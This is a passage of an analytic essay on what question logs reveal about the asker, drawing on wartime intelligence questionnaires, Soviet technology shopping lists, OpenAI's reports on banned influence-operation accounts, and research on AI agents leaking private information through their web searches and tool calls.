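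Masterman has fewer examples of questions that revealed a specific plan in time for anybody to act. In December 1944 the Germans asked about the combat readiness of two American airborne divisions near Châlons-sur-Marne. He thinks this pointed to the Ardennes offensive, which began soon afterwards and surprised the Allies. Writers have made a similar, much-disputed claim about the questions on Pearl Harbor that Germany gave a double agent in 1941. It is easier to see which questions mattered after an attack has happened.

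Masterman judged that careful study of all the questions would have given an accurate picture of Germany's main interests and intentions throughout the war, and that the British could have made more use of them. But he had helped to run the system he was assessing, and he knew by then how the war had gone. The British also had advantages that a rival member reading the advisor's log would lack. They controlled the people receiving the questions, and they could read many of Germany's own messages. Cowden's *OSS Double-Agent Operations in World War II* describes how MI5 and its foreign-intelligence counterpart, MI6, used decrypted German radio traffic to find the spies. According to Masterman, secret sources also showed whether Berlin believed the agents' reports.

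### The Soviet shopping list

Four decades later, Western governments obtained a much more explicit set of questions. The Soviet Union had set up a KGB unit, Directorate T, in 1970 to collect Western science and technology. Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who evaluated the material it collected, volunteered to spy for French intelligence, which gave him the code name Farewell. Weiss (1996) reports in *Duping the Soviets* that he photographed and handed over 4,000 KGB documents. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981.

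The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) explains how the Soviet requirements were drawn up. The Military Industrial Commission turned requests from designers in twelve industries into lists and divided the work among the KGB, military intelligence and at least four other agencies. An entry could include the ministries that wanted the item, its priority, the most the state would pay and the agency that should get it. The white paper estimates that about 5,000 Soviet military projects a year benefited from Western technology. The Air & Space Forces Association's *How the Secrets Moved East* (1997) attributes the same estimate to Vetrov's documents, so the white paper probably drew on them.

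The commission had written down Soviet priorities in these lists and put prices on them, so a reader hardly needed to infer them. It approved more than 50,000 roubles, or about $140,000 at the time, for documents on the control system of the American space shuttle, and more than 200,000 roubles for research papers on American missile defence. Questions to the advisor would not come with prices, so a reader would have to infer how much the asker valued the answers.

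One entry from the 1970s was a request for components and documents for the digital memory of an American cruise missile's computer. Three ministries wanted this material, and the request had the highest priority. American analysts connected it with a Soviet effort to build long-range cruise missiles, which needed large memories for navigation, and with the trouble Soviet engineers had in making such computers reliable. The analysts could interpret the request so fully only because they already knew something about Soviet missiles and computers.

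The lists were most useful as a guide to weaknesses. The Air & Space Forces Association says that Vetrov's papers gave NATO its first accurate picture of what the Soviets didn't have. But the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Projected Soviet Technological Needs* says that only some of the requirements in naval technology were for things the Soviets couldn't readily get. Others were for equipment they could produce themselves, so a request could reflect a wish to save money or time rather than an inability to do the work.

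It also matters whether the spies had already met a requirement. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reports that in the early 1980s the Soviets issued more than 3,500 requirements a year and met about a third of them each year. Weiss says that Directorate T's collectors had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of theirs. The figures probably differ because the first covers the whole Soviet effort in single years, while the second seems to cover one organisation over a longer period. Vetrov supplied reports on unmet objectives as well as successes, so Western readers could tell which gaps were still open.

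Some American officials had suspected the campaign for years, partly because of what Soviet visitors asked to see. In one case, leading figures from the Soviet computer and electronics industry got visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the tour, which left the Defense Department too little time to object. When Weiss and others asked for an intelligence effort to investigate this behaviour, they were told there was no evidence of a grand design.

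They already knew about the most important weakness, too. A study that Weiss had led for President Nixon concluded that the Soviet Union was short of computers, and in 1974 Nixon barred the sale of the most powerful ones. Vetrov added details about which items the Soviets were looking for and who was looking for them.

### From the shopping list to sabotage

In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the United States supply some of the items on the list, altered to pass inspection and fail later. He argued that the scheme would work even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would then distrust everything their spies had stolen. Casey liked the idea and Reagan approved of it enthusiastically.

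Weiss says that the CIA, the Defense Department and the FBI carried out the operation with help from American companies. He says that doctored computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, that the Soviets installed flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, and that defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. His article appeared in the CIA's journal, and he was in a position to know about the proposal and the decision to go ahead. His account of the damage inside the Soviet Union is less reliable, because it is a participant's summary that cites a magazine report rather than the operation's records.

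Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force who had worked on Reagan's National Security Council staff, wrote in his 2004 memoir that software sabotaged by the CIA had caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. A former KGB officer from the region denied it, and no public document has confirmed it. Weiss mentions the flawed turbines but no explosion. The argument that the shopping list helped the West deceive the Soviets doesn't depend on Reed's story.

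It is also hard to say how much of the damage to Soviet espionage came from reading the requirements. Vetrov had named more than 200 of the directorate's officers abroad, and Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 officers and sources, which they could have done without seeing the questions. There was some disagreement about the size of the original problem, too. One former official recalled that the FBI thought people were overstating the losses, while the Pentagon, which produced the white paper, had an interest in tighter export controls.

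The requirements stayed useful after Soviet authorities arrested Vetrov in 1982, because the Soviet Union couldn't quickly fix the weaknesses he had exposed. Weiss cites Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, who wrote in 1994 that the country had trailed the West by fifteen years in computers and microelectronics.

### Operation RYAN

In 1981 the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a worldwide effort to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. They called it RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Information from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, showed Western governments what Soviet officers were told to look for. He and the historian Christopher Andrew later published many of the instructions.

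In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its London station instructions on possible warning signs. Officers were to watch for unusual numbers of lit windows and parked cars at government buildings, and for evacuation arrangements for officials and their families. Headquarters also thought that church leaders and bankers might be warned in advance. Another sign was a rise in the price paid to blood donors. British donors are unpaid, so this item, like the German questions about the crusher tank, showed Western readers what the asker had wrong about their country.

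The instructions had several possible explanations. The Soviet leadership might have feared a Western first strike, or it might have been setting up the sort of warning system any nuclear power would want. A government planning its own attack would also want to know whether the other side was on alert. Western leaders knew they weren't preparing a first strike, so they could rule out the possibility that the KGB was responding to a real plan and treat the list as evidence of what Moscow believed.

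The same knowledge made it hard to believe that the fear was real. In a May 1984 intelligence estimate, American analysts concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict with the United States. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the episode in 1990, including the NATO exercise Able Archer in November 1983, and thought that the analysts had dismissed the fear too quickly. Historians still disagree about how close the Soviet Union came to believing that an attack was under way.

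Gordievsky said that his colleagues in London didn't expect a Western attack but reported alarming signs anyway because headquarters had asked for them. The instructions were therefore better evidence about the leaders who ordered the operation than about the officers who carried it out. They revealed that early warning was a priority and that the leaders feared having no time to respond, which was a vulnerability. They didn't reveal a plan to attack, though a government that searches so hard for warning signs may have some idea of what it will do if it finds them.

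His reports reached Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan and gave both a reason to reassure Moscow. Reassurance is a very different use of a rival's questions from feeding false answers to German gunners or faulty chips to the KGB. A member that read questions another had asked the advisor out of fear could also respond with reassurance, if it recognised the fear.

### Suspicious requests to American contractors

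The British and American readers in these cases had obtained instructions meant for the other side's people. Defence companies usually see only the request that follows, from someone who knows the company may be suspicious and words it accordingly. A confidential advisor log would resemble the KGB's lists, but it would become more like a company's inbox once the questions were public.

The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) collects reports of suspicious contacts from companies cleared to hold classified information. In a January summary of its latest annual analysis, which covers 2025, DCSA (2026) said that job applications were the most common method, at 28% of reported attempts to collect information. Approaches to experts, including offers of paid consulting, made up 21%, and misuse of business relationships such as partnerships and supply contracts made up 16%.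 Email was used in 32% of the incidents, and entities from East Asia and the Pacific accounted for 43%.

Only some of these approaches are questions in the ordinary sense. A paid consultation consists largely of questions, but someone who sends in a résumé is trying to get into a position to learn things. The choice of employer still reveals something about what the applicant, or whoever is behind the application, wants to know. In compiling its list of the most sought-after technologies, which includes aeronautic systems and software, the agency tries to infer foreign priorities from thousands of such choices.

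Questions reveal much less about the asker's weaknesses and plans. A request for aircraft technology might come from a country that can't design the technology itself, wants to save money, or is looking for a way to shoot the aircraft down. A company does have one advantage because, like B with its second tunnel, it can tell when a question shows that a secret has leaked.

The percentages cover only the incidents that companies noticed and reported. DCSA may well be right that there has been a shift from purely technical cyberattacks towards methods that target people, but an odd job application is easier to notice than a successful computer intrusion. The regional figure has a similar problem, because a competent service will try to hide where a request comes from.

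Most suspicious contacts don't lead to credible reports of enemy activity. Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries* quotes an official who said the agency extracts 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports from about 30,000 suspicious contacts a year. That is roughly one in seven, even though someone had already judged each contact suspicious. The proportion would probably be lower for someone reading an advisor's logs, who would start with every question a member had asked, including routine ones about subjects like fisheries.

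## How much can be inferred from the queries people and AI agents send today?

Chatbot companies already keep and read logs much like those a shared advisor would hold. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, looks for accounts that break its rules, bans them and publishes some of the cases. One case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is close to a natural test of what a request reveals on its own, because ChatGPT refused to help.

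In mid-October 2025 a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and who became prime minister soon afterwards. The user suggested that operators post hostile comments about her, and that others pose as foreign residents and email Japanese politicians to complain about her stance on immigration. The user also wanted to stir up anger about living costs, her supposed far-right leanings and American tariffs, and to spread cheerful comments about life in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign.

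The first request showed the plan, although ChatGPT gave no help with it, and the second showed that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The first request was also a good guide to what followed, because the status report covered five of the six lines of attack and left out only Inner Mongolia, which had started the quarrel.

OpenAI had to infer very little to learn of this plan, though, because the user had typed it out. Most of what OpenAI learned came from text the user had asked for help improving, which corresponds to the attached files in an advisor's log. If the user had only asked which issues divided Japanese voters, the question could just as easily have come from a journalist or a student.

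OpenAI's investigators also had evidence from outside the log. The status report mentioned a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", and they found it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October, next to memes about Takaichi and American tariffs. Hardly anyone had seen the posts, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views.

The investigators couldn't confirm many of the user's other claims, including that 300 people in one province worked on influence operations and that operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident. Someone writing a status report for superiors has a reason to make the work sound impressive. A member that read a rival's pasted documents would likewise know what officials had told their minister, but not whether it was true.

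In another case from the same report, the questions were more ordinary. A few accounts, probably in China, asked where US federal offices were, which states had the most federal agencies and officials, and which websites American economists and financiers used to look for work. They also asked about Voice of America presenters and how to install face-swapping software. A recruitment agency might have asked all of this except the question about face-swapping. OpenAI suspected an attempt to recruit informants, mainly because the same accounts asked for emails offering officials and policy analysts paid consulting work. The emails were in the name of a supposed Hong Kong firm, but the users wrote in the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland. Defence contractors report approaches like these to DCSA. OpenAI saw these at the drafting stage and could not tell whether anyone had sent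 them.

The requests in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) are again mostly explicit. One group of accounts asked ChatGPT to outline an AI system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" from social media, download videos for analysis and send out risk notifications. ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing data but no ideas for collecting it. As in the Takaichi case, the request described the project even though the answer contained little.

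The group also asked for risk assessments of protests, petitioners, crowds in Shanghai and traffic enforcement, in wording typical of China's public security system. OpenAI inferred from this whose interests the accounts probably served, but couldn't establish which institution the users worked for. A second group made inference easier by uploading a report on its own work. The objectives in the report included building credible social media accounts that the platforms' detection systems would miss.

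An advisor's log would normally name the member, but the person who typed a question might not know why it was being asked. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), Russian operatives set up a fake research centre, ostensibly to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, and hired people there who apparently did its research in good faith. If those employees had asked an advisor their research questions, their logged questions would have reflected a sincere interest in the Indian diaspora.

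All these cases concern accounts that OpenAI had already chosen to investigate and ban. They can't show how many other users asked similar things for innocent reasons, and someone reading the logs would need that number to know how often suspicion was justified.

### What an AI agent's searches give away

Experiments can measure leakage more exactly, because the researchers know the truth in advance. The best of them for this purpose studied AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. Members' staff would probably use agents to question the advisor, so the habits of agents matter as well as those of ministers.

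*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that do research for a company using both its private documents and the web. An outsider, such as the search engine provider, can see the web searches but not the documents. The paper examined how much of the documents the outsider could reconstruct from the searches.

Researchers built 1,001 tasks, each a chain of two to seven questions in which later questions depend on earlier answers. In one example, the agent needs to know how much the online traffic of Lee's Market, an invented food retailer, grew in 2020. It searches the web for this twice. The answer, 15%, is in a private document, and the next question in the chain is about something else that was 15%, so the agent's third search contains that figure. None of the three searches states how much traffic grew at Lee's Market, but an observer who reads them in order can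 guess.

This is the mosaic effect, in which harmless-looking items reveal something sensitive when combined. The idea predates AI agents, and Gurung and colleagues cite a 2005 article by David Pozen on national security and the US Freedom of Information Act. Follow-up questions in an advisor's log could reveal the answers in the same way.

The observer in these tests was another AI model, StepFun-3.5-Flash, which received the searches in order and nothing else. The researchers measured three levels of leakage:

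- Intent leakage: the observer correctly guessed at least one question that the agent was researching.
- Answer leakage: given a list of questions about the private documents, the observer answered at least one correctly.
- Full-information leakage: the observer stated a true private fact without any such list to guide it.

The main measure, privacy leakage, counts a task if any of the observer's answers or claims was even partly right. It does not cover intent.

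The fullest results are for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, on 344 test tasks about a company that it hadn't met in training.

| Share of test tasks | Before training | Trained for task success | Trained for task success and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved completely | 48.7% | 59.3% | 58.1% |
| Privacy leakage | 34.0% | 51.8% | 6.5% |
| Intent leakage | 51.1% | 63.5% | 24.2% |
| Answer leakage | 18.7% | 28.5% | 3.5% |
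| Full-information leakage | 11.7% | 17.1% | 0.6% |

Training for task success made the agent solve more tasks but also leak much more information. It ran 7.4 web searches per task instead of 3.8, which gave the observer more queries to draw inferences from. When training also penalised leakage, the agent solved nearly as many tasks and leaked far less, mostly because it worded its searches differently and rarely named the company.

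A variation on the privacy training gives some idea of how much the mosaic effect mattered. The agent sent its searches in batches. Penalizing only what each batch revealed by itself reduced privacy leakage to 15.1%, while also penalizing what each batch revealed in combination with earlier ones reduced it to 6.5%. Warning an agent without the privacy training that outsiders might see its searches reduced leakage to 25.5%, apparently because it searched less, and it solved slightly fewer tasks.

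*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, summarises this work as showing that agents which perform better tend to leak more. That fits the effect of training for task success, but not the comparison of six models without that training. Gemma4-31B-IT solved the most tasks (63.6%) and had the lowest privacy leakage (9.7%), while GPT-OSS-20B solved 52.4% with leakage of 42.9%. So an agent can do good research without leaking much, at least on tasks designed to be solvable without leaking. A member that wants advice on its own budget may be unable to get it without revealing private information.

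The intent figures are the highest, but they are less relevant to planned moves than they look, because "intent" here means the research question and not the reason for asking it. One agent searched for "MediConn Solutions cloud migration announcement Q1 2025 infrastructure percentage". It's easy to guess that it was looking for the percentage of MediConn's infrastructure that had moved to the cloud, but someone reading an advisor's log would already have the question. The researchers never asked the observer why MediConn cared, for example whether it was about to drop a supplier, so the 51% doesn't measure how often a reader could discover a plan. The lower two rows of the table are more relevant to members, because they measure how often the questions reveal private facts, some of which would be vulnerabilities.

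### Did a stronger observer learn more?

Gurung and colleagues repeated part of the test with a much stronger model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, as the observer. On the same 100 tasks, the untrained agent's measured privacy leakage rose from 38.3% to 52.0%, and its intent leakage rose from 51.3% to 96.3%. Intent leakage also rose for the agent with privacy training, from 19.0% to 75.7%.

With the stronger model, full-information leakage for the untrained agent roughly doubled, from 11.7% to 23.0%, but answer leakage stayed about the same, at 19.0% and 18.0%. Perhaps the stronger model was mainly better at working out what to look for, which gave it no advantage when it was given the questions.

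These comparisons have a serious weakness because Opus replaced the original model as both observer and judge, and a more generous judge would also produce higher figures. In a separate comparison of 300 runs, the average intent score was 3.27 out of 5 with the original model and 4.40 with Opus. Agreement between the two was 0.74 on answer leakage but only 0.39 on intent, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The jump in intent leakage from 51% to 96% may therefore be due more to how Opus scores than to how well it infers intent. The rise in privacy leakage is more believable, but some of it could have the same cause.

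The experiment also has limits as a model of an advisor's log. The private documents came from only three invented companies. The observer saw every search for a task, in order, with no other users' searches mixed in, a setup Gurung and colleagues describe as a stress test. They also built the tasks to provoke leaks. For example, they kept a linking question only if trial searches for its answer included the detail that linked it to the previous question. Agents doing ordinary work would probably leak less often.

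A member's log would be harder to interpret in one way, because it would mix the work of many officials on unrelated subjects. But it would also cover years, and the mosaic effect gets stronger as questions accumulate. Publishing only the questions would give every reader the complete, ordered record that the observer had in this test, unless the rules delayed or omitted some questions.

### Personal traits

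*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) tested whether Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, could infer people's age bracket, gender and country from their ChatGPT histories. 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their histories along with these three facts. Before running the test, the researchers removed messages in which users stated such facts outright.

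The model was scored with F1, which combines the share of its guesses that were right with the share of true cases it found. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, whereas always guessing the most common category would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. For at least half of the users whose country or gender it reliably got right, the model needed only the first 5% of their messages. Some guesses were easy because a user who writes in Portuguese, for example, is probably from Brazil.

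The model mistook about half of the women for men, placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, and didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Its explanations showed that it had treated technical questions as a sign of a man or a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and up-to-date interests as a sign of youth. An analyst would make the same kind of mistake by assuming that any question about centrifuges sent from a certain country must concern weapons.

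Zaman and Garimella also compared chat histories with search histories for 212 of the Indian users. Chats were better for predicting education (0.78, against 0.73 for Google searches), age and voting preference. Google searches were better for income (0.62 against 0.56), and YouTube searches were best for religion. Neither kind of record was clearly more revealing, so a member that kept its questions as short as search terms might not hide much.

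Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, studied tool calls, the requests an AI agent sends to outside services such as maps and shops. They invented 1,000 people with 17 traits each and had an agent carry out tasks for them in travel, health, shopping and career learning. An AI observer that saw nothing about a person guessed 18.0% of the traits correctly. It got 26.3% right after seeing the tool calls from one task and 32.8% after seeing those from all four.

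These figures are much worse than Zaman and Garimella's, but the test was harder. The observer in the main comparison saw one task instead of a whole history. Of the things it had to guess, 16,000 (nearly a quarter) were names, phone numbers, email addresses and identity numbers, and it got 35 of these right. It did far better on religious belief (50%) and citizenship (58%).

Duan and colleagues also varied which parts of the record the observer could see. In one condition, which is close to publishing only the questions, the observer saw the content of the agent's requests but not the results that came back. It got 27.7% of the traits right, slightly more than the 26.3% it got when it saw both. Withholding the results did not protect the users, possibly because the results included many options unrelated to the user, which distracted the observer.

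The observer scored 14.5%, worse than guessing, when it saw only the names of the services and the order of the calls. This suggests that a log without its wording would be fairly safe, but *Security of Deep Research Agents* describes other work in which the sequence of websites an agent visited and the pattern of its network traffic were enough to infer the user's hidden prompt and characteristics. The results may differ because a website's address often reveals the subject, while a call to a map service could be about almost anything.

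Duan and colleagues studied only fictional users, and an AI that had read each user's full profile wrote that user's tasks. Real people may express their traits less clearly.

Plans are harder to infer than traits. A person's country usually stays the same for years, so nearly every message they send is evidence about it, whereas a plan might exist for six weeks and affect a dozen questions. For most of these traits, the observer could choose from a short list, and the researchers had the right answer to check against. Nobody has a complete list of what a government might do, and the government wouldn't confirm a correct guess. Of the six attributes Zaman and Garimella tested on the Indian users, voting preference is the closest to a decision, and its best score (0.52) was lower than the best score for any of the others.

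Most of a member's traits, such as being an island or having a navy, would already be public. The closest thing to a trait in an advisor's log would be a lasting priority, like worry about water supplies. The trait studies make it likely that a reader could find such priorities, but they give much less evidence that a reader could find planned moves.

*IntentMiner* (2025) comes slightly closer to revealing plans. It uses an AI model to infer what a user was trying to achieve from the tools an agent called, the details it sent and the results it received. But this goal is only the user's immediate request, such as an errand, and the model is also given the results, which would be withheld if only the questions were published.

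### Asking the advisor to read the log

Nobody has tested a system that reads query logs better than human experts do, so any claim about what the advisor could infer from a rival's questions rests on reasoning rather than test results.

Suppose B shows the advisor the questions A asked about fuel and sea mines. The advisor could draft a blockade plan, a sanctions plan and a hundred others, work out what A would need to know for each, and compare that with A's questions. This is Ramírez and Geffner's "planning in reverse", but without the formal model of the world that their program needs. A human team could do the same for a few plans it had already thought of. The advisor could presumably do it for many more, and notice connections between questions that a team would send to different specialists.

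The advisor could also reconstruct many of the answers the operator had withheld. If B asks the advisor A's question about fuel, B will probably get roughly the answer A got, unless A had attached files. The advisor could then check whether that answer had prompted A's question about mines, and if so give that question less weight. Withholding answers would therefore protect A less from other members than from the public, because members can use the advisor.

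On average, even a perfect reader couldn't learn more about A's plans from a log than the mutual information between those plans and A's questions, and it would still need to know the base rates.

It is unclear how far today's models fall short of that limit. In Zaman and Garimella's preliminary tests, a smaller model (8 billion parameters) identified users' countries 68% of the time, and a larger one (70 billion) did so 83% of the time. But the four models that Duan and colleagues compared all scored between 25% and 28%, although the most expensive cost more than twenty times as much to run as the cheapest. A superhuman reader would add little if those four models had already found most of the clues in the tool calls, but it might add a great deal if they had all missed the same ones.

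B's request would go into the log too. If only the questions were published, A would see which of its questions had alarmed B. B could avoid this by using its own AI, which would be weaker than the advisor but would leave no public record.

If the advisor could also use A's confidential files, its reply to B might disclose their contents rather than an inference from the published questions. The operator would have to keep each member's material out of the advisor's answers to the others. Even then, A could not tell an accurate guess about its plans from a leak.

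## How often would someone reading the questions be wrong?

Researchers can check an AI observer's guesses against the right answers. Governments that read a rival's questions have usually had to wait for events to show whether they guessed right, and by then it may be too late to act. In 1941 American officials had two sets of questions about Pearl Harbor, the US Pacific Fleet's base in Hawaii, well before Japan attacked it on 7 December. Neither set led them to expect the attack, and people still disagree about whether either should have.

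### Tokyo's request to Honolulu

On 24 September 1941, Japan's foreign minister, Toyoda, asked the consulate in Honolulu for a new kind of report on the ships in Pearl Harbor. He divided the harbour into five areas, including East Loch and the water between Ford Island and the arsenal. He wanted to know the types of warship present, and cared less about ships at anchor than about those tied up at wharves and buoys. He also asked the consulate to mention, if possible, when two or more ships were alongside the same wharf.

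The US Army translated the message on 9 October, fifteen days after Tokyo sent it and about two months before the attack. According to the Ashburton Guardian's *Pearl Harbour* (1945), the navy's intelligence chief, Theodore Wilkinson, later said that he and his staff took the message as another example of Japan's "meticulous attention to detail" and inferred that the Japanese wanted to know which ships might threaten them elsewhere.

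This was a reasonable interpretation. A navy preparing to move into Southeast Asia would want to know whether the American fleet was still in port. Tokyo also told the consulate it could abbreviate as much as it liked, so the five areas might only have been a way to shorten telegrams. But knowing which ships share a wharf is more useful for planning a torpedo attack than for counting ships, because the outer ship shields the inner one. The request was therefore more probable if Japan was planning an attack, but how much more depended on how often Tokyo asked for such details when it wasn't planning one.

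*Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a study by the CIA's predecessor, the Central Intelligence Group, lists six places besides Pearl Harbor where Wilkinson said the Japanese were investigating naval installations: Seattle, Bremerton, Long Beach, San Diego, Panama and Manila. Japan attacked the Philippines at almost the same time as Hawaii, but it did not attack the other five. An officer who had treated interest in a port as a warning of an attack on it would have been right about two of the seven ports, Pearl Harbor and Manila.

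The Honolulu request was unusually precise, though. *Section III. Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, part of a later US Navy inquiry, describes a 5 November message about Manila in which Japan's naval staff asked about airports, the number and types of planes, warships and the army's equipment. That request was broader, and answering it didn't require a map of the harbour.

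On 15 November Tokyo followed up by asking Honolulu to report on the ships in harbour at least twice a week, at irregular times, and to take extra care over secrecy. American translators finished this message on 3 December, but they didn't get to some others until after the attack, including one in which Tokyo first asked about certain defences of the fleet.

The congressional committee that investigated the attack decided that nobody reading the harbour request and related messages could have concluded that they were a bombing plan. But it thought Washington should have sent them to the commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short. The *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995), a later Defense Department review, agrees that this information might have led the two commanders to see Hawaii as a likely target.

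By 1945 Wilkinson was calling the request a precise bombing plan. But the Central Intelligence Group notes that Japanese officials interrogated after the war did not list the consulate's berthing reports among the information the attacking force had used. So it is still unclear how closely the request was connected with the attack.

### The Popov questionnaire

The Germans gave the other set of questions to Dusko Popov, a Yugoslav lawyer whom British intelligence ran as a double agent under the name Tricycle. In August 1941 he carried them, in photographs the size of full stops, to the United States, where the Germans wanted him to set up a spy network. Masterman says the questionnaire filled about three typed pages and a third of it concerned Hawaii. His committee had copies from 19 August, and the FBI enlarged the photographs.

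Masterman called the questionnaire a "sombre but unregarded warning" of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Most of its questions were general, such as how many bombers the United States built each month. The ones about Hawaii asked for sketches of named airfields, with the positions of hangars, workshops, and bomb and fuel depots, and for exact details of Pearl Harbor's power installations and dry docks. Popov would presumably spend much of his time in the eastern states, so it was odd to ask him about Hawaii. Masterman thought it fair to deduce that Pearl Harbor would be the first target if the United States entered the war, and that plans to attack it were well advanced by August.

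Germany might plausibly have asked on Japan's behalf. In November 1940 British aircraft had attacked the Italian fleet in harbour at Taranto. Foy writes, in a 2018 review of *Into the Lion's Mouth*, an admiring biography of Popov, that Japanese strategists were interested in how the raid had worked and that Popov's German handlers expected Japan to attack the United States in a similar way.

The deduction about the target is better supported than the one about timing. Someone planning a bombing raid might ask detailed questions about hangars and fuel depots, but so might a saboteur or an ally assessing how long the American fleet could operate from Hawaii. When the Japanese attacked, they hit the airfields but left the fuel tanks and most of the repair shops alone. Nothing Masterman quotes from the questionnaire mentions Japan or a date.

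American commanders also knew that Pearl Harbor was a possible target. Kimmel wrote in February 1941 that a surprise attack was possible, and in March two officers responsible for Hawaii's air defence wrote in an estimate that the fleet could be attacked from the air without any warning from intelligence. The questionnaire could have made commanders take the possibility more seriously, but they mainly needed to know when an attack would come.

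Much of the argument since has been about what J. Edgar Hoover's FBI did with the questions. Bratzel and Rout (1982) discussed this in *Pearl Harbor, Microdots, and J. Edgar Hoover*, and the journal that published it printed an exchange of letters about it the next year. Foy says the US military never received a warning and that none of eight official investigations mentioned Popov or the questionnaire. But even if Hoover mishandled the document, a careful reader might still not have predicted the attack from it.

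The behaviour of Masterman's own committee is some evidence against his claim. Its members knew Popov's case well and heard the questionnaire read out in August, yet they didn't press its importance on the Americans. Masterman blames their inexperience, saying they were still wary of giving opinions and mistrusted their own judgement. The questions about Hawaii may also have looked much less striking before December.

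### Signals, noise and hindsight

The New York Review of Books credits Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* with first applying the concepts of information theory to the intelligence about the attack. In her terms, a signal is evidence that points to a particular danger or enemy intention, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it. She argued that American officials had plenty of signals but couldn't pick them out, because the noise gave them good reasons to expect something else.

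Noise in this sense can be accurate. Tokyo's questions about Manila were noise to somebody trying to protect Hawaii, even though they were a signal to somebody trying to protect the Philippines. The Department of Defense's *The "Magic" Background of Pearl Harbor* gives an idea of how much noise there was. Its volume for August to October 1941 includes the Honolulu request alongside inquiries from Tokyo about a floating dry dock in the Philippines and the cruiser *Houston*, and material on Panama's military installations, Brazilian airfields and British shipping near the Cape of Good Hope.

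Once people know that Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, they search the files for questions about Pearl Harbor and easily see that an attacker would have asked them. They tend not to count how often Tokyo asked similar questions about places it never attacked, although the likelihood ratio depends on that too.

The congressional committee judged Kimmel and Short more harshly than Wohlstetter did. It concluded that they had enough information to make a correct estimate, and some of that information had nothing to do with questions. On 1 December Japanese warships changed their radio call signs after one month instead of the usual six. The next day Kimmel's intelligence officer told him there was no reliable information about four Japanese aircraft carriers. Kimmel accepted an estimate that they were probably in home waters.

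Independent evidence of this kind would have made the harbour request more alarming. Kimmel knew about the missing carriers but hadn't seen the request. Wilkinson had seen the request and knew the navy had lost track of carriers, but he still saw no confirmation that Hawaii was a target. Better evidence existed in Japanese naval messages, but nobody translated them until 1945. Parker (2013), in *Pearl Harbor Revisited*, a history published by the National Security Agency, blames the decision to concentrate on diplomatic messages instead. The foreword says the naval messages clearly pointed to a carrier strike force with a distant target in the Pacific. That judgement also has the benefit of hindsight, but a fleet assembling for a strike is much harder to explain innocently than a question about wharves.

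### Who ordered the pictures of Pahalgam?

On 22 April 2025 terrorists killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. A few weeks later ThePrint, an Indian news site, found what looked like a warning in the records of Maxar Technologies, an American satellite company. *Orders for Pahalgam satellite images from US firm peaked* reported at least 12 orders for high-resolution images of the area between 2 and 22 February, twice the usual number. There were none in March, one on 12 April and two in the week after the attack.

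An order for an image is much like a question, because it shows where and when somebody wants to look. The records ThePrint saw gave the dates of the orders but not the buyers or the resolution of the images, so they resemble a query log without the askers' names.

ThePrint pointed to a Pakistani company, BSI, which had become a Maxar partner the year before the orders began. A US court had sentenced BSI's founder to a year in prison for illegally exporting computer equipment to Pakistan's atomic energy agency. Several specialists told ThePrint that the coincidence couldn't be dismissed, but a scientist at India's space agency said it was unclear whether the images could have been used to plan the attack.

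In ThePrint's *Controversial Pakistani firm BSI removed as partner from US satellite company's website*, a Maxar spokesman denies the connection with BSI, saying that BSI had not asked for new images of the area that year and had not ordered any from the archive. ThePrint acknowledges having no direct evidence against BSI. The denial doesn't cover other buyers, and Maxar has more than 120 partners. Indian government agencies are also customers, so somebody defending Kashmir might have placed the orders.

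The rise itself is weak evidence. If the usual number is about six orders every three weeks, and each arrives independently, 12 or more would arrive by chance in about 2% of three-week periods. ThePrint also mentions images of five other sensitive parts of the region. Watching all six areas for a year gives about 100 three-week periods, so about two such peaks a year would be normal.

The orders don't seem to have been independent. At a steady six every three weeks, the chance of a March without any orders would be about 1 in 7,000. The orders evidently came in bunches, perhaps because one customer wanted a series of pictures, and bunching makes peaks even more common.

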